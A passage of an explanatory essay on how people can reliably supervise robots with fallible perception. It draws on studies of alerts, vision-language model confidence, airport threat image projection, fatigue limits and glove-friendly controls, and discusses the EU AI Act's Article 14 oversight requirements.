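Multiplying the averages suggests that useless alerts fell from about nine to four per session, while useful ones fell only from about eight to seven. People explored more and found the work easier.

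Participants in this study also had to look at a picture of each object the robot detected and accept or reject the robot's label. This is the task that matters for perception errors, and they did it under the pressure of a second job. Jiang and colleagues measured exploration, alerts and workload, but did not measure how many wrong labels people accepted. People may have caught more wrong labels if the learned alerts freed their attention, and researchers could perhaps still check this in the recordings.

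Some robots have no usable confidence score to set a threshold on. Pathak and Krishna tested six small, open vision-language models on diagnosing simulated failures. One model's stated confidence was 50% for every failed grasp, and another's was 100% every time, even when its answer was that the cause could not be determined. When the researchers moved "cannot be determined" from the end of the list of answers to the beginning, some models went from giving that answer nearly every time to almost never. Larger models may do better, but these results are a good reason to base a robot's decision to ask a person on measured accuracy instead of the model's stated confidence.

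The same experiment suggests two simpler improvements. First, a robot should check its other sensors before it interrupts anyone. A program that read the gripper's force sensors could identify the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time, compared with about 55% for the best program using camera images. Second, a robot should offer a short menu of fixed answers, which is also easier to use in gloves. When the simulated person answered in everyday language instead of the exact words on the robot's list, accuracy fell sharply in two of the four models tested, from 79% to 54% in one and from 77% to 48% in the other.

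### Planting errors to keep people looking

Somebody still has to notice silent errors. Airport screeners have the same problem with bombs and guns in luggage, which they almost never see. Airports address this with threat image projection, which is compulsory in many countries, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The system adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the image of a real bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately reveals whether the weapon was artificial. If it was, the screener must check the bag again without the added image, so that the test can't hide a real threat.

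The clearest benefit is that an employer learns how much each person misses. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed four years of results from a European airport, where the system had planted 1.2 million threats in about 2.9% of the bag images viewed by 728 screeners. Screeners' scores on these tests predicted how well they did when people tried to smuggle real weapons past them.

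They take a while to do so. About 100 planted threats per person gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. Reliability grows with the number of tests. If a test has reliability r, one that is k times as long has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

By this formula, reaching 0.8 takes about 170 planted threats, and 0.9 about 390. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects somebody's job.

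It is unclear whether planted threats make people better at finding real ones. By making targets seem more common, they should weaken the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss rare targets, but people also raise more false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, volunteers in a simulated screening task found more cancers when the researchers planted extra ones. In one experiment, though, false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and people became no better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

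The signal detection formulas give the same pattern. The worker with a sensitivity of 2 who tries only to be right as often as possible misses 90 of 100 real errors in 10,000 items. If the employer plants 300 more errors, so that 4% of items look wrong, the worker's best criterion falls from 3.3 to 2.6. The worker still misses about 72 of the real errors, and raises about 46 false alarms instead of 5. Catching 18 more blades is well worth 41 more needless stops.

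Planted items may also look fake. In Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger's *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), about one planted threat in six lay at an odd angle to the things around it or seemed to pass through a solid object. These odd angles helped screeners spot some threats. The researchers estimate that without the odd angles, screeners at the airport would have missed 12.8% of planted threats instead of 11.7%, a small difference.

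A robot's supervisor could get the same kind of test. The screen would show a wrong label while the robot kept the right one, and if the supervisor didn't object within a few seconds, the screen would reveal the mistake. The arm must never act on the planted label. Recordings of the robot's real mistakes would make better tests than invented ones, because they include the hazy views that mislead both cameras and people. The tests should also cover many kinds of error, since planted items mainly help people find other items of the same kind.

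Planting errors would help with detection, and a supervisor who has to choose the right label would also practise diagnosis and entry. But it would test only how well people watch the screen, so somebody who does the job properly by checking the gripper through the window would score badly. Assessing an individual would also be slow. At three planted errors a shift, the airport figures imply that it would take 33 shifts to reach a reliability of 0.7 and about 130 to reach 0.9. An employer could judge a team much sooner by pooling the results.

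### Limits on watching, and sensing fatigue

The EU's 2015 aviation security rules limit screeners to about 20 minutes of continuous X-ray image review, followed by at least ten minutes away from the images. Evidence from screening supports this limit less strongly than Mackworth's clock experiments do. Buser and Sterchi (2018), in *Session Duration of the X-Ray Screening Task Up for Debate*, compared screeners who took breaks with others who did not and found no difference in performance. False alarms fell slightly during the first 20 minutes and then stayed level.

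The results may differ because a screener judges a new bag every few seconds and gets immediate feedback on planted threats, while Mackworth's participants stared at a pointer. Watching a reliable robot is probably more like watching the pointer. It would therefore be unwise to base two-hour watches on the screening result, though it does suggest that making the work more active could help as much as shortening it.

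Rotation requires fewer extra staff if people do other useful work between turns. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners moved between four jobs at the checkpoint about every 20 minutes. If people rested instead, 20 minutes on and ten off would take three people for every two posts. Putting on and taking off a sealed suit could use up the whole break, so suited workers would need longer turns. Each person taking over also has to find out what the robot is doing, and may be slow to spot an error in the first minute or two.

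Sensors could trigger a break only when somebody needs one. But neither Uber's driver-facing camera nor the brain recordings of air traffic controllers provide evidence that an alarm helps people catch more of a machine's errors. False alarms are again a problem. If an operator is drowsy for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, a sensor that checks every minute, detects 80% of drowsy minutes and wrongly flags 5% of alert ones would raise about 42 alarms, 23 of them false.

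A camera also has to see the person's eyes, and a fogged visor may block its view. Workers may reasonably object to a camera that reports them to a supervisor. On current evidence, a fixed limit on how long a person monitors the system at a stretch is easier to justify than a sensor.

### Voice, gaze and large buttons

Controls designed for gloved or masked workers help with the last step of a correction, entering the fix. The best evidence for large, well-separated targets is the trouble the Marines had with closely spaced buttons. Such targets are inexpensive, but they limit how many choices fit on a screen at once, which matters when a worker must pick one of 20 labels for a robot.

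In *HATS*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one person steers two robot arms by hand while software controls two more. The person can use spoken commands to make the software-controlled arms pause, retry or stop, which leaves both hands free for steering. These commands prevented 90% of the collisions the team set up as a test, and the one failure came from a speech-recognition error. That implies only about ten attempts, so the true success rate could be anywhere from roughly 55% to nearly 100%.

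Recognising a command took 1.5 seconds. An arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel another 37 centimetres in that time, which is too far if it is carrying a blade towards a bag. The team kept a physical emergency stop as a last resort. Saying "stop" also made the arms return to their starting positions, so an arm holding a blade would keep moving it. Nobody wore a mask in the tests, and masks distort speech, so the error rate could be much higher for someone wearing a respirator.

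A person can also select a target without speaking, by looking at it. *MIHRAGe* (Baptista, Gerszberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people who can't use their arms. The user stares at a point on a projected surface for two seconds, then chooses an action from a menu that appears there. The selected point was 1.46 cm from the target on average and 3.65 cm at worst, so a round button would have to be more than 7 cm across to include every selection. Users picked up a block in 95% of attempts but placed it correctly in only 65%, partly because the robot let go of it slightly above the table.

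These figures come from four people who wrote the paper and knew exactly how the system worked. The eye tracker is a pair of glasses with a camera on the front, so it would have to fit under a mask and record through the visor. Gaze could suit a robot that has stopped and needs a person to pick one of a few large options. For an emergency stop, a large button or a foot pedal, like the one in the Lausanne raspberry experiment, seems better than voice or gaze because it needs no recognition software.

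### When nobody answers

A tired or busy person will sometimes fail to respond, so designers have to decide what the robot does then. This default can't make people notice more, but it determines what happens when they miss a question. A robot that waits for an answer gets less work done, while one that acts on its best guess can put a blade in the wrong bag.

Stopping is usually the right default for a robot arm at a bench, but it can be dangerous elsewhere. A driverless car that halts in a traffic lane may cause a collision or block an ambulance, and Waymo's cars blocked traffic during the San Francisco power failure. An arm that cuts its power while holding something heavy may drop it. To stop safely, these machines must first make a movement, such as pulling over to the kerb or lowering the load, and they must do it without the perception that has just failed.

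Setting a doubtful item aside for a person to deal with elsewhere, as Amazon does, keeps the line running. It also spares a worker in a suit or at the end of a night shift from having to judge the item, because somebody rested can do so later, at a desk with a clear picture. However, the items set aside take up space, which is scarce in a glovebox, and a site may limit how much radioactive material can lie in one place.

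If the robot gets no answer and has to choose a bin, it should weigh the harm of each mistake instead of taking the likeliest label, using the same rule that Taylor and colleagues use for false alarms. If a blade in the soft waste is 99 times as bad as a rag in the sharps bin, the robot should treat anything with at least a 1% chance of being a blade as sharp. The blade that the software scores as cloth at 0.95 would still go into the sharps bin, provided that "blade" gets at least 0.01 of the remaining 0.05. The rule protects people only if the probabilities are accurate.

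Retrying works well for dropped parcels but helps much less with a wrong label, unless the robot first moves the object or the camera to get a different view. Designers also need to limit the number of attempts, since each may push the blade further into the rags.

### What Article 14 requires

European law will soon require some of these designs. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, providers must design systems that the Act classes as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, overrule it, and bring it to a halt in a safe state with a button or similar procedure.

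The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. This is an unusual and welcome requirement in a law, but Uber's phone ban and Mackworth's warning about the danger zone suggest that awareness does little to prevent the problem.

The Act doesn't cover every robot. Under the 2024 text, AI is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU product laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. Software that keeps a robot arm away from a worker's hands could qualify, but a warehouse robot's parcel detector probably would not. Article 14 does not bind carmakers directly, because cars fall under separate vehicle rules, which have to take the Act's requirements into account. The Act also doesn't govern a robot built for and used only at a site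 in Britain, such as Sellafield, or in the United States.

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 also postponed these duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including some in critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment changed other provisions too, so a robot maker should check how the current text treats machinery.

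Article 14 does not specify how well oversight has to work. Another article requires providers to state the system's accuracy, which corresponds to e in the formula for the residual error rate. Providers do not have to measure d, the chance that a person notices a silent error, or w, the rate at which people spoil correct outputs. A provider could therefore supply a stop button, a manual and a warning about automation bias without knowing whether supervisors catch nine errors in ten or only one. EU aviation rules go further by requiring extra training for baggage screeners who miss too many planted threats. A similar test would give regulators a number to enforce under Article 14.
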